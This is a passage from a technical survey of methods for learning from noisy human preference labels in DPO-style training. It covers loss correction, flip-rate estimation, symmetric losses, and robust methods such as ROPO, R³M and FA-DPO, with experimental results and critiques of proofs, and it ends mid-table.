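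This is good evidence that backward correction can undo heavy uniform noise when its assumptions hold. But the test was favourable, because the flips were exactly uniform and none of the comparisons were close. The reward also cannot exceed 1, so a policy that pushes its margins much too far still gets the maximum reward, and the experiment can't distinguish recovery from overshooting. The standard deviations in the paper describe the spread between generated reviews, not between repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell how stable the smaller differences are. In later comparisons by other researchers, robust DPO often did no better than DPO.

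### A loss with no floor

The guarantee for backward correction holds on average over many labels, but most pairs in a preference dataset have only one. On a single pair at ε = 0.2, the corrected loss is ℓ(m) − m/3. This is −0.95 at a margin of 3 and −10 at a margin of 30, and it falls without limit as the margin grows.

The ordinary loss also keeps falling as the margin grows, but its gradient with respect to the margin shrinks towards zero, whereas the backward loss's gradient never drops below 1/3 in magnitude. A network that can tell pairs apart can therefore increase their margins in proportion to the number of training steps, rather than its logarithm, as easily for wrong labels as for right ones. Unbiasedness doesn't prevent this, because it holds for predictions fixed before the labels are drawn, and a network that memorises has fitted its predictions to the labels it received.

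Even without memorisation, the corrected loss is very noisy. For the pair with a margin of 3, the corrected loss is −0.95 when the label is right and 4.05 when it is wrong. The average is the clean loss of 0.049, but the standard deviation is 2, and it rises to 7.3 at a flip rate of 40%.

These problems may explain why backward correction sometimes did worse than no correction on images. In Patrini and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, with 20% uniform noise and the true matrix supplied, a 14-layer network reached 83.7% accuracy with no correction, 81.5% with backward correction and 85.6% with forward correction. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the figures were 57.9%, 55.1% and 64.0%. They ran each experiment once, and suspected that matrix inversion or the changed shape of the loss made training harder.

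Forward correction keeps the loss on any pair at or above −log(1 − ε), because the noisy prediction can't exceed 1 − ε. Toner and Storkey (2023), in *Label Noise*, point out that this bound is still too low to prevent overfitting. If the clean labels are unanimous and 40% are flipped, a network that memorises everything can reach a training loss of 0.511, while a model that predicts the true preferences perfectly, but not which labels were flipped, has a loss of 0.673. A training loss between the two indicates overfitting.

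The proposed remedy is to set a bound B at the perfect model's loss and train on the absolute difference between the average batch loss and B. When the batch loss drops below B, the updates reverse direction until the loss rises back to B. If preferences are unanimous, B depends only on the flip rate ε. Real comparisons include honest disagreement, which raises the perfect model's loss, so a bound calculated from ε alone would be too low and would stop only part of the overfitting.

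Lin, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Do We Need to Penalize Variance of Losses*, tried another way of keeping a forward-corrected image network from fitting wrong labels. They rewarded variance in the loss across examples, which reduces the weight of examples with a large loss. The average loss on wrongly labelled images then stayed high during training, and test accuracy improved. They supplied the true matrix in this demonstration, so a bad estimate of the noise did not cause the overfitting.

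Robust DPO on a language model is probably less prone to go wrong than these image networks. The film-review experiment made only 1.6 passes over the data (1,000 steps of 16 pairs each). But a developer who runs it for many passes relies on early stopping even more than with ordinary DPO.

### Estimating the flip rate

The simplest way to estimate ε is to have careful annotators relabel a random sample. If they find 50 errors in 500 comparisons, the estimate is 10%, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Patrini and colleagues did something similar for a million clothing photos, using the 50,000 that also had curated labels.

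They also give a method for estimating the flip rate ε without clean labels. It relies on anchor points, which are examples whose true label is certain. In comparison data, these are pairs on which everyone would agree. If flips are uniform, the better reply in such a pair gets a share 1 − ε of the labels, the highest share possible for any pair. So one trains an ordinary model on the noisy labels and subtracts its highest predicted probability from one. If that probability is 85%, the estimate is 15%.

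This method fails if the model has memorised its labels, because a single pair predicted at 99.9% would give an estimate of 0.1%. Patrini and colleagues therefore used the 97th percentile of the predictions in most experiments, but results still varied. On the film reviews with uneven flips, a recurrent network with forward correction was nearly as accurate with the estimated matrix (84.2%) as with the true one (84.7%). On handwritten digits with heavy noise between similar digits, accuracy fell from 97.3% with the true matrix to 64.9% with the estimate.

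de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, replace the single most confident prediction with a count over many. Applied to comparisons, the method would run as follows:

1. Train a model on half of the noisy comparisons.
2. In the other half, select the pairs on which the model is most confident, with a minimum number of pairs.
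3. Count how often the recorded label contradicts the model. That share is the estimated flip rate.

If 120 of 1,000 selected labels contradict the model, the estimate is 12%, with a standard error of about one point. The probabilities no longer have to be accurate, as long as the model can find easy pairs. de Juan and colleagues prove that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of selected examples, down to a bias that depends on how ambiguous those examples are. If 3% of people honestly disagree on the selected pairs and the true flip rate is 10%, the estimate averages 12.4%. If a dataset has no clear-cut examples, more data cannot remove the bias.

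Many researchers tune ε by cross-validation instead of estimating it, as Natarajan and colleagues and Chowdhury and colleagues did in experiments. On Anthropic's comparisons, whose flip rate is unknown, Chowdhury and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and chose 0.1 because it gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs. But ε mostly affects the size of the margins, which accuracy ignores. The ordinary loss on held-out labels is worse, since it favours a model that has learned the flips. The backward loss can't be compared across values of ε, because a larger ε can lower it without improving the model. The forward loss is the safest choice, as it measures how well the model and the assumed flip rate together predict the recorded labels.

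### What a wrong estimate does

If the developer assumes a flip rate of e, either correction gives a single pair a fitted probability of (p̃ − e)/(1 − 2e), where p̃ is the share of recorded labels for A. The table shows the resulting margins with unlimited data when the true flip rate is 20%.

| True margin | Assumed 10% | Assumed 20% | Assumed 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 2 | 3.10 |
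| 4 | 1.83 | 4 | no finite margin |
| 8 | 1.94 | 8 | no finite margin |

Assuming too little noise leaves the margins partly flattened. Assuming too much stretches them, and if the share of labels that agree on a pair exceeds 1 − e, where e is the assumed flip rate, no finite margin is large enough. With an assumed rate of 25%, this happens on every pair where more than 92% of people truly prefer the same reply.

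Wei and colleagues' results show that the loss can fall far below zero when the correction assumes too high a flip rate. On a small two-class dataset, the loss on clean labels was 0.180. With 10% of the labels flipped, it was 0.198 when corrected for a 10% flip rate and −61,893 when corrected for 30%.

Guessing low is therefore safer. Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing the transition matrix with the identity matrix, which assumes less noise than estimated. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that values between 0.05 and 0.2 cover most real annotation noise, but that range is too wide to pick a value from without evidence. If the true rate is 5% and a developer picks 20%, the margin grows without limit on every pair where more than 83% of people agree.

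### Telling flips from disagreement

All these estimates depend on separating wrong labels from honest minority answers, which is often impossible from the labels alone. *Dual T* (2020) explains the general problem for classifiers. If one transition matrix and one set of true probabilities explain the recorded labels, another matrix with different true probabilities can explain them equally well. Choosing between them requires an assumption about the clean labels, such as the existence of anchor points.

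InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, which could reflect labelling errors or real differences in preference. Two labels would agree 73% of the time if everyone truly preferred the same reply in each pair and 16% of the labels were flipped, or if nobody made a mistake and people were split 84 to 16 on each pair. In the second case, the true margin is 1.65 and no correction is needed. A developer who assumed a 16% flip rate would wrongly treat each 84 to 16 split as a unanimous preference.

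Relabelling by experts doesn't fully establish which labels are wrong, because an expert who disagrees with the recorded label may have a different preference. A large training loss doesn't show that a label is wrong either. Cordeiro and Carneiro (2020), in *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, note that hard examples with correct labels can look just like mislabelled ones.

The Bradley–Terry model offers one way to estimate the flip rate. In the example with A, B and C, the noisy log-odds don't add up as the model requires, and only correcting for a flip rate of 20% makes them consistent. In principle, a developer could learn ε along with the rewards by minimising the forward loss. But people's real preferences may not follow the Bradley–Terry model, and this method would count every departure from it as noise. A single value of ε is also an average across pairs. *Reliability-Weighted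 Direct Preference Optimization* found that, in simulations with flipped comparisons, correcting each pair by a different amount estimated the true parameters more accurately than robust DPO or a correction for a single flip rate published by the statistician Copas in 1988.

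## Losses that limit the influence of wrong labels

Loss correction depends on an estimate of the flip rate, and a poor estimate makes the margins between replies too small or too large. Robust losses avoid the estimate by changing how much a label affects training when it contradicts the model. This change also distorts the margins, so most robust losses preserve at best the order of the replies.

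### Symmetric losses

Let m again be the labelled winner's score minus the labelled loser's. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals the same constant K at every margin. Suppose labels flip uniformly at rate ε. If the loss on the true label is ℓ(m), the average loss on the recorded label is

(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m) = (1 − ε)ℓ(m) + ε(K − ℓ(m)) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m) + εK

When ε is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so the reward that minimises the average loss on noisy labels also minimises it on clean labels. This holds for any mix of pairs and any model, however limited, and does not require knowing ε. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) credits the result to two papers by Ghosh and colleagues from 2015 and 2017.

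The table compares the logistic loss with three symmetric losses. The last three columns show how strongly a label pushes the margin in the direction that matches the label.

| Loss | Formula | Push at m = −3 | Push at m = 0 | Push at m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−m)) | 0.953 | 0.5 | 0.047 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^m) | 0.045 | 0.25 | 0.045 |
| Ramp | ½ − m/2, kept between 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
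| Unhinged | 1 − m | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A symmetric loss has the same slope at m and −m, so a label for A and a label for B push the margin equally hard in opposite directions. The logistic loss is not symmetric. At a margin of 3, a wrong label pushes 20 times as hard as a right one, so flipping 20% of the labels is enough to pull the margin down. The sigmoid loss is symmetric, so the 80% of labels that are right always outweigh the 20% that are wrong.

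The unhinged loss is the only convex loss in this family. If ℓ is convex, then so is ℓ(−m) = K − ℓ(m), which means ℓ must be a straight line. A sloping line has no lower bound, so the unhinged loss shares the main weakness of backward correction. The sigmoid and ramp losses are bounded below but not convex. Under these two losses, labels that the model strongly contradicts have almost no effect on training, including correct labels on pairs that the model has badly wrong. DPO starts at a good point for these losses, because every implicit margin is initially zero, where their gradient is large.

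### What happens to the margins

If a share p of people prefer A, the average symmetric loss on the pair is (2p − 1)ℓ(m) plus a constant, where m is now A's score minus B's. For any p above one half, the best margin is wherever ℓ is lowest, regardless of the exact value of p. Whether 51% or 99% of people prefer A, the sigmoid loss pushes the margin towards infinity, and any margin of at least 1 minimises the ramp loss. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* that the minimiser of any symmetric loss that can classify correctly depends only on whether p is above or below one half.

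In practice, training stops before the margins become infinite, so their sizes depend partly on how long it runs. Suppose two margins start at zero and can move freely under the sigmoid loss, one for a 60% preference and one for a 99% preference. When the number of steps times the step size reaches 1,000, the margins are about 5.2 and 6.9, while the true margins are 0.4 and 4.6. The stronger preference still has the larger margin, but the model gives the 60% preference a probability above 99%.

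A model that loses the margins can also lose part of the ranking. In the earlier example with four replies, a model trained with the logistic loss on clean labels ranks the best reply, D, above A because it learns how far each is above C. A model trained with a symmetric loss learns only that D beats C, A beats B and B beats C, which is consistent with either order of A and D. Nishimori and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that every pair has some chance of appearing in the data. Under that assumption, a symmetric loss preserves the ranking under uniform flips, and their policy-improvement theorem applies.

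### Tests on digit images

In symmetric preference optimisation (SymPO), Nishimori and colleagues put DPO's implicit reward into a symmetric loss. Before trying SymPO on language models, they tested the losses on a separate reward model that scores images of handwritten digits. The true reward of an image is its digit, so under the Bradley–Terry formula a 7 is preferred to a 5 with probability σ(2). They drew 10,000 training labels from this formula, flipped a share of them, and trained a small convolutional network for 100 passes over the data. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the network scored the larger digit higher, averaged over five runs.

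| Loss | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8 | 73.9 | 58.3 |
| Hinge | 89.4 | 74.5 | 57.6 |
| Unhinged | 77.7 | 74.0 | 61.6 |
| Ramp | 92.2 | 86.8 | 70.8 |
| Sigmoid | 91.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 |

The logistic loss probably lost accuracy because a network that sees the same 10,000 labels 100 times can memorise the wrong ones. The sigmoid and ramp losses resist this because their gradients shrink once the model's prediction contradicts a label. The symmetry proof does not explain the gap by itself, since the logistic loss would also rank the digits correctly with unlimited labels and evenly mixed pairs. The unhinged loss is symmetric, but its gradient never shrinks, and it did poorly even without flipped labels.

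A gradient that fades on badly misclassified examples is not enough to make a loss robust to wrong labels either. Charoenphakdee and colleagues tested the savage loss, which is bounded and has this fading gradient but is not symmetric, on small networks trained with heavily corrupted labels. On one dataset it reached a balanced accuracy of 75.9%, against 80.2% for the logistic loss and 95.4% for the sigmoid loss. The unhinged loss did best on that dataset, at 96.7%, but it often failed with convolutional networks. They also designed a convex compromise, the barrier hinge loss, which is a straight line within a chosen range of margins and rises steeply outside it. It performed well with both kinds of network.

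### Tests on language models

For the language tests, Nishimori and colleagues used Llama-3.2 3B-Instruct and 20,000 comparisons each from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. They fine-tuned the model on the preferred replies, then trained it for one pass on the comparisons with β = 0.1. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each new reply was more helpful than a reference reply. The table gives the win rates in percent.

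| Method | HH-RLHF, no flips | HH-RLHF, 40% flips | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| Conservative DPO | 84.3 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 54.4 |
| Robust DPO | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| SymPO, ramp | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| SymPO, sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

On UltraFeedback, the sigmoid loss with 40% of the labels flipped did as well as DPO with none flipped. Its lead over DPO was 3.0 points without added flips and 5.2 with them. On HH-RLHF, the lead grew from 1.3 points to 2.5. About half of the advantage was therefore present without the added flips, though that half may come from errors already in the data.

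The figures are averages over ten rounds of generating replies, and results varied by one to two points between rounds. This variation reflects randomness in sampling but not in training, so the significance tests make small differences look more certain than they are.

### Why robust DPO did not help here

Nishimori and colleagues gave robust DPO the true rate of added flips, and it still did no better than DPO. This conflicts with the film-review experiment of Chowdhury and colleagues, where robust DPO clearly beat DPO at a flip rate of 40%.

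The SymPO paper's robust DPO baseline may have been wrong. The paper prints the robust DPO loss with the sign used in label smoothing, which would make it conservative DPO multiplied by 5 at a flip rate of 40%. This may only be a misprint, because the paper also prints conservative DPO with its two weights swapped. With no flips, that formula would train the model towards the rejected reply, yet conservative DPO scored 84.3%, almost the same as DPO, so the experiments must have used a different formula. The released code could settle whether the same is true of robust DPO.

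The data also differ because the added flips were the only noise in the film-review task, whereas HH-RLHF already contains wrong labels. If 20% were already wrong, flipping 40% at random raises the total to 44%, and a correction for 40% removes only part of the flattening. Where people honestly disagree, the correct margins are also smaller, so the correction has less to restore.

A third possible explanation, that training was too short for the losses to diverge, doesn't fit the sigmoid loss's 5.2-point lead over DPO. When every margin is zero, DPO, conservative DPO, robust DPO and the sigmoid loss all push in the same direction and differ only in strength, and common optimisers largely cancel differences in strength. The margins must therefore have grown enough for the choice of loss to matter.

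None of these experiments varies one of these factors while holding the rest fixed. The closest evidence comes from *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which compared the methods on two language models and three datasets, tuning robust DPO's assumed flip rate each time. With 40% added flips, robust DPO beat DPO in all six combinations, by between 0.5 and 10.8 points. It did so in three of the six with 20% added flips and in none without added flips. This suggests robust DPO can help outside the film-review task, but only when the noise is heavy.

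Liang and colleagues also found that DPO on noisy labels generally got worse after the first pass. On a summarisation task with 20% of labels flipped, its win rate with Mistral-7B fell from 56.8% after one pass to 48.6% after three. The SymPO tests used a single pass, which leaves a robust method less damage to prevent. But the film-review experiment lasted only 1.6 passes, so training length cannot be the whole explanation.

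### One-sided noise is not uniform noise

Nishimori and colleagues claim that their guarantee also covers noise that favours one side, such as an annotator who prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3's regardless of quality. They argue that one can always swap the two replies in a comparison, which reverses the label, so one-sided noise is equivalent to uniform noise at the average rate. The abstract of the 2026 journal version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, still includes this claim, and Liang and colleagues make the same claim in a sentence.

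When label errors depend on which reply people prefer, they can reverse the apparent preference even if the average flip rate is below 50%. Suppose people prefer the newer model's reply 30% of the time. An annotator records those preferences correctly but flips 40% of the preferences for the older model's reply. The newer model's reply then gets 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 58% of the recorded labels and appears better. The average flip rate is 0.7 × 0.4 = 28%. If flips at that rate were uniform, the newer model's reply would get 41% of the labels and correctly appear worse.

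The proof has three steps, and the third one fails:

1. Swapping the two replies along with the label leaves the loss unchanged. This is true, because the margin and the label both change sign.
2. After randomly swapping half of the pairs, the flip rate averaged over the whole dataset is the same whether the first or the second reply truly won. This is also true, and here the rate is 28%.
3. The noise is therefore uniform. This would require the same flip rate within every pair, whichever reply won.

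In the example, swapping the replies puts the older model's reply first, but the annotator's bias follows the reply to its new position. The older model's wins still flip 40% of the time, and the newer model's never do. The proof uses only the average flip rate over all pairs, not the rate for each pair.

The argument would work if the bias depended on screen position and the software showed each pair equally often in both orders. Each reply's wins would then flip 20% of the time, and the newer model's reply would get 38% of the labels. But the software has to shuffle the replies before the annotator sees them. Shuffling the finished dataset doesn't help, because the reward model can still distinguish the newer model's replies by their content.

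These flip rates reverse the ranking whenever people prefer the newer model's reply between 17% and 50% of the time. A symmetric loss makes the error larger. On the pair where the wrong reply gets 58% of the labels, the logistic loss settles at a margin of 0.32 in favour of that reply, while the sigmoid loss, which is symmetric, pushes the margin towards infinity. In the paper's own illustration, people always agree, so flip rates below one half cannot reverse any pair. The experiments used only uniform flips, so they do not test the claim.

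### ROPO

Liang and colleagues' method, robust preference optimisation (ROPO), combines DPO's logistic loss with the sigmoid loss:

(4α/(1 + α)²) · (−log σ(m)) + (4α²/(1 + α)²) · σ(−m)

The sigmoid part has α times the weight of the logistic part, and α was 14 in the main experiments. On a pair with a margin of 3, a wrong label pushes with strength 0.39 and a right one with 0.17. The ratio is about 2, compared with 20 for the logistic loss and 1 for the sigmoid loss.

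The logistic part keeps the best margin finite and makes it depend on the share of labels that agree. If 60% of the recorded labels favour A, the model learns a probability of 88%, and if 80% do, it learns 98%. These probabilities are too extreme, but stronger preferences still get larger margins, which a purely symmetric loss does not guarantee.

The full method also filters the data after a round of training, dropping the 20% of comparisons with the largest loss. For each dropped comparison, the model writes three new replies to the prompt. The method compares these with the two original replies, labels the new replies as the losers, and adds the comparison with the smallest loss to the dataset. On one task, wrongly labelled comparisons made up 60% of those with the largest ROPO loss, compared with about 34% of those with the largest DPO loss.

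The loss seems to have helped most in Liang and colleagues' tests of Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, although they call filtering the most effective part. With 40% added flips, DPO had a win rate of 82.7%. The new loss alone raised it to 86.3%, adding filtering raised it to 88.1%, and adding the new replies lowered it slightly to 87.7%. Without added flips, the loss alone scored 1.4 points below DPO. Nishimori and colleagues also tested the loss alone and found it better than DPO at every flip rate, though slightly worse than their sigmoid loss at 40% flips.

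### An outlier term for each comparison

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assume that most labels are sound and a few are badly wrong. Their method, R³M, adds a separate number δ to each comparison's margin m, so the probability of the recorded label becomes σ(m + δ). A large δ can account for a label that contradicts the reward. The loss includes a penalty of λδ, which keeps most δ values at zero.

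For a given reward, the best δ has an exact formula:

δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0)

Whenever δ is above zero, m + δ equals log(1/λ − 1), and the loss's gradient with respect to the margin m has size λ. R³M is therefore equivalent to the logistic loss with the size of each label's gradient capped at λ. Suppose λ = 0.3 and the reward model favours the better response by a margin of 3. A wrong label then has a gradient of size 0.3 instead of 0.953, while a right label still has one of size 0.047. The loss stays convex because the gradient levels off at λ and doesn't shrink as m falls further.

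The cap also reduces the influence of honest minority votes. On clean labels with a true margin of 1, the margin that minimizes the loss at λ = 0.3 is 2.1, and large margins are overestimated by about 1.2. R³M preserves the order of a single pair but exaggerates its margin. Moving λ closer to 1 reduces this distortion, along with the protection against wrong labels.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error in the learned rewards is at most proportional to (s + d)/n, where s is the number of corrupted comparisons, d the number of possible prompt–reply combinations and n the number of comparisons. A few errors therefore have little effect, but if a fixed share of labels is wrong, s/n does not shrink as the data grow, so the theorem does not guarantee recovery of the true rewards.

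The theorem also supports the method less than it appears to. It sets the penalty weight to 1/n in a loss averaged over n comparisons, which is equivalent to λ = 1 for each comparison. At that value, raising δ always increases the penalty by more than it reduces the logistic loss, so every δ is zero and R³M reduces to the ordinary logistic loss. The result therefore shows that ordinary training can tolerate a few errors, and evidence for the outlier terms has to come from the experiments.

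Those experiments used three simulated robots and three kinds of artificial error:

- Stochastic errors come from a Bradley–Terry annotator whose choices are closer to 50/50 than they should be.
- Myopic errors come from an annotator who gives too much weight to the end of each clip.
- Irrational errors are flips on the pairs with the largest true difference in reward.

Averaged over ten runs, R³M beat the logistic loss in 26 of 27 settings, though the ranges often overlapped. With strongly stochastic labels, R³M gave the Ant robot 85% of the return it gets from training on the true reward, compared with 67% for the logistic loss. Irrational errors, which mislabel the clearest comparisons, were much harder to handle. When they affected 6% of the labels, Ant reached 92% with R³M and 88% without it. When they affected 25%, the figures fell to 26% and 21%, so limiting the influence of wrong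 labels helped little.

The comparison somewhat favours R³M because Bukharin and colleagues tried nine values of λ for it and selected settings by the robot's true return, which nobody could measure if human judgement were the only guide. They also randomly flipped labels in a dialogue dataset and a summarisation dataset. R³M combined with DPO beat plain DPO at every flip rate they tried, and the combination did well on the unaltered datasets too.

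Two newer methods give less weight to comparisons with suspect labels. *RE-PO* estimates the probability that each label is correct and weights the comparison accordingly. For example, if 20% of labels are flipped and the model gives a recorded label a 5% chance, the probability that the label is correct is about 17% by Bayes' rule. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) gives less weight to comparisons whose margins are fragile under small changes to the model, and reports higher accuracy than other robust methods on HH-RLHF with random flips.

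### Training against the worst plausible preference

Distributionally robust methods minimise the loss for the worst case within some distance of the data. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, restrict the worst case to the preference probabilities and leave the prompts and replies alone. Their method, DPO-PRO, needs a soft label q for each pair, such as the share of several annotators who chose A. If the model currently favours A, the training target becomes

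q − √(ρq(1 − q))

and if it favours B, the square root is added instead. The result stays between 0 and 1, and ρ sets how far the target can move.

With ρ = 0.1, a soft label of 80% becomes a target of 67% when the model favours A, and the best margin drops from 1.39 to 0.72. If q is between 35% and 65%, the target always favours the reply that the model currently ranks lower, so the best margin is zero. DPO-PRO therefore shrinks reward differences and removes them when preferences are close. It does not correct for flipped labels, which have already pulled q towards one half. When a comparison has a single human label, q is 0 or 1, so the square root is zero and the method is identical to DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing such labels first.

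The DPO-PRO paper tested the method on UltraFeedback with soft labels from an existing reward model, which also served as the true preference. At a flip rate of 30%, DPO had a win rate of 28.2%, and the three versions of DPO-PRO had between 27.0% and 27.8%. This contradicts the paper's claim that DPO-PRO beat the other methods at every noise level on the measures based on that reward model. DPO-PRO led at 60%, with up to 24.1% against 21.8%. At that rate most labels on a clear-cut pair favour the worse reply, so a method that learns less from them has an advantage.

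In a second test, a language model wrote reward functions for allocating phone calls in a maternal health programme. With 30% of labels flipped, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons and DPO won 45.0%. Without flips, DPO-PRO won 35.3% and DPO won 55.0%. Wrong labels should not raise a method's win rate by nearly 29 points, so chance probably explains much of this result.

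## When errors depend on the pair being compared

The guarantees for loss correction and for symmetric losses both assume that every comparison is equally likely to be mislabeled. But real mistakes cluster on certain pairs. An annotator would never choose a reply that gives out a singer's home address, but may well choose the wrong one of two long history essays when they differ only by one incorrect date.

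### Where annotators slip

Annotators make mistakes on similar replies because the difference is easy to overlook. Long replies take more effort to read, and tired annotators start to skim. When a pair is confusing, annotators rely on rough signs of quality such as length and a confident tone.

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) found such clusters in the labels of AI annotators. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models that take both images and text, to choose the better of two pictures. In one task, a cart has to keep a pole upright. The smallest model chose the wrong picture 45.8% of the time, mostly when the pole leaned at almost the same angle in both. A controller trained on these labels still learned to balance the pole, with a final return of −201 (closer to zero is better). A controller trained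 on labels flipped uniformly at random at the same rate failed completely, with a return of −2,237. Mistakes on near-identical pictures do little harm because the two situations deserve nearly the same reward.

Errors from overlooked details are more serious. In another task, where a robot arm has to move a football into a goal, the models sometimes missed a ball that was partly hidden by the goal frame or already in the net. Even the largest model mislabelled 29.6% of these pairs, and no arm learned the task. However, uniform flips at the same rates also prevented learning.

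### What a single flip rate gets wrong

Suppose annotators mislabel 5% of the easy pairs in a dataset and 35% of the hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. A developer who relabels a random sample finds a flip rate of 20% and corrects the loss for that rate. The table shows the resulting margins with unlimited data.

| True margin | Easy pair, no correction | Easy pair, corrected for 20% | Hard pair, no correction | Hard pair, corrected for 20% |
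|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.71 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1.68 | no finite margin | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2.65 | no finite margin | 0.60 | 1.05 |

The correction overshoots on easy pairs and falls short on hard ones. It also makes their fitted margins less comparable. When both have a true margin of 1, the easy pair's fitted margin is 3.2 times the hard pair's before correction and 3.6 times after. A chatbot trained on these rewards would improve most in qualities that annotators can check quickly, such as formatting, and least in those that take work to check, such as factual accuracy.

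### When most labels on a pair are wrong

The two replies stay in the right order in every row of that table because both flip rates are below one half. Suppose careful people would all agree on two of the earlier examples, the study pair and the tax pair. In the study pair, annotators choose the useless remark over the sensible advice 4% of the time. In the tax pair, 60% of hurried annotators choose the long, wrong answer over the short, correct one. If pairs like these are equally common, the average flip rate is 32%, which is below one half even though most hurried annotators get the tax pair wrong.

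On the tax pair, the logistic loss settles at a margin of 0.41 in favour of the wrong answer. Label smoothing with s = 0.1 reduces this to 0.32. Correcting the loss for the average flip rate raises it to 1.25, and the sigmoid loss pushes it towards infinity, as it did with the bias towards the newer model. These methods can change the size of the margin, but the reply with more than half of the recorded labels always ranks higher. The methods that best restore true preferences elsewhere therefore increase the error most on this pair.

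The model can still rank the correct answer higher if it applies what it learned from other pairs. This is more likely when pairs like the one about tax are rare. If there are thousands of them, a flexible network can learn to prefer long answers to tax questions without changing its other rankings.

### A strong preference with errors or a weak one without

Estimating a separate flip rate for each pair would allow for such errors, but it makes flips even harder to tell from honest disagreement, since every pair then has its own unknown rate. If 70% of the labels on a pair favour A, people may be split 70/30 with no mistakes, everyone may prefer A with 30% of the labels flipped, or everyone may prefer B with 70% flipped. Collecting more labels from the same annotators would not distinguish between these explanations.

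With a constant flip rate, the log-odds for A over B and B over C no longer sum to the log-odds for A over C, and this mismatch can reveal the flips. The check can fail when the flip rate depends on the margin. Suppose the flip rate is 25% on near-ties, about 20% at a true margin of 2 and about 4.5% at a true margin of 6. The recorded labels then have log-odds of about 1 and 3 at those two margins. If the flip rate follows the same curve in between, all the log-odds are half the true margins, so they remain additive. No test on the labels can distinguish this dataset from one produced by flawless annotators whose preferences are half as strong. This case does little harm, since the ranking survives and tuning β cancels a constant factor.

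Labels alone therefore can't distinguish flips from weak preferences, so a developer needs a further assumption. A developer can assume, for example, that flips depend on only a few features, such as length. All pairs with similar lengths then share a flip rate, which the developer can estimate from anchor points, the pairs among them where one reply is almost certainly preferred. If people genuinely disagree about all the long replies, the estimate for those replies will be too high because it counts that disagreement as flips.

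A developer also has to assume that most labels are right, because if we reverse every preference and replace every flip rate ε with 1 − ε, the predicted labels stay the same.

We can also assume that similar replies deserve similar scores, so a label is suspect if it contradicts the labels on similar replies. The safest approach is probably to have experts relabel separate samples of easy and hard pairs, to the extent that their preferences match those of the people the model is meant to serve.

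### FA-DPO

*When Human Preferences Flip* presents flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), which assumes that flips depend on a few features. It uses the loss from forward correction, but with a separate flip rate εₓ for each comparison x:

−log(εₓ + (1 − 2εₓ)σ(m))

A small logistic regression estimates εₓ from the replies' length, log-probability under the policy (a rough measure of how hard they are to read) and implicit reward. For each property, it uses the average over the two replies and the absolute difference between them.

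The strength and direction of a label's effect on training depend on its estimated flip rate, εₓ. Suppose the model ranks the recorded winner below the loser by a margin of 1. With εₓ = 0, the label pushes the margin towards the recorded winner with strength 0.731, as in DPO. At a flip rate of 20%, the strength is 0.326, and at 50% it is zero. At 80%, the push reverses direction, with strength 0.185, because the label is now evidence for the other reply. A method with a single flip rate below one half cannot reverse a label.

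Training alternates between the two models:

1. Train the language model briefly with ordinary DPO as a warm-up.
2. Hold the language model fixed and fit the flip model by lowering the loss over a number of batches.
3. Hold the flip model fixed and train the language model on the same loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The warm-up matters because the loss has the same value when all preferences and flip rates are reversed. If most labels are right, a short run of DPO should start the process closer to the correct preferences than to the reversed ones. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, leaving out the warm-up lowered accuracy from 98.4% to 77.0% with one training schedule and by about 14 points with two others.

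The paper proves two theorems about FA-DPO. The first shows that the loss leads to the clean-data solution if the flip rates are known. The second shows that gradient descent quickly finds the right flip model if the language model already predicts the true preference probabilities and these stay away from one half. The latter condition is needed because flipping the labels on an evenly split pair doesn't change the label probabilities. Neither theorem shows that the alternating procedure finds both models when neither is known at the start.

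The choice of features also limits which errors FA-DPO can represent. All six features stay the same when the two replies swap places, so the flip rate can depend on how much the lengths differ but not on whether the longer reply is better. Hurried annotators who favour length make mistakes only when the shorter reply is better. If they always choose the longer reply, FA-DPO can fit their labels perfectly with a preference for long replies and a flip rate of zero.

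### FA-DPO with injected flips

The main experiments trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on UltraFeedback and on HH_Golden, a variant of HH-RLHF with a much larger gap in quality between the preferred and rejected replies. The table shows the results with 40% of the labels flipped. Accuracy is the percentage of clean test pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the trained model's reply better than the reply from the model before preference training.

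| Method | UltraFeedback, accuracy | UltraFeedback, win rate | HH_Golden, accuracy | HH_Golden, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.9 | 64.4 | 58.6 | 26.9 |
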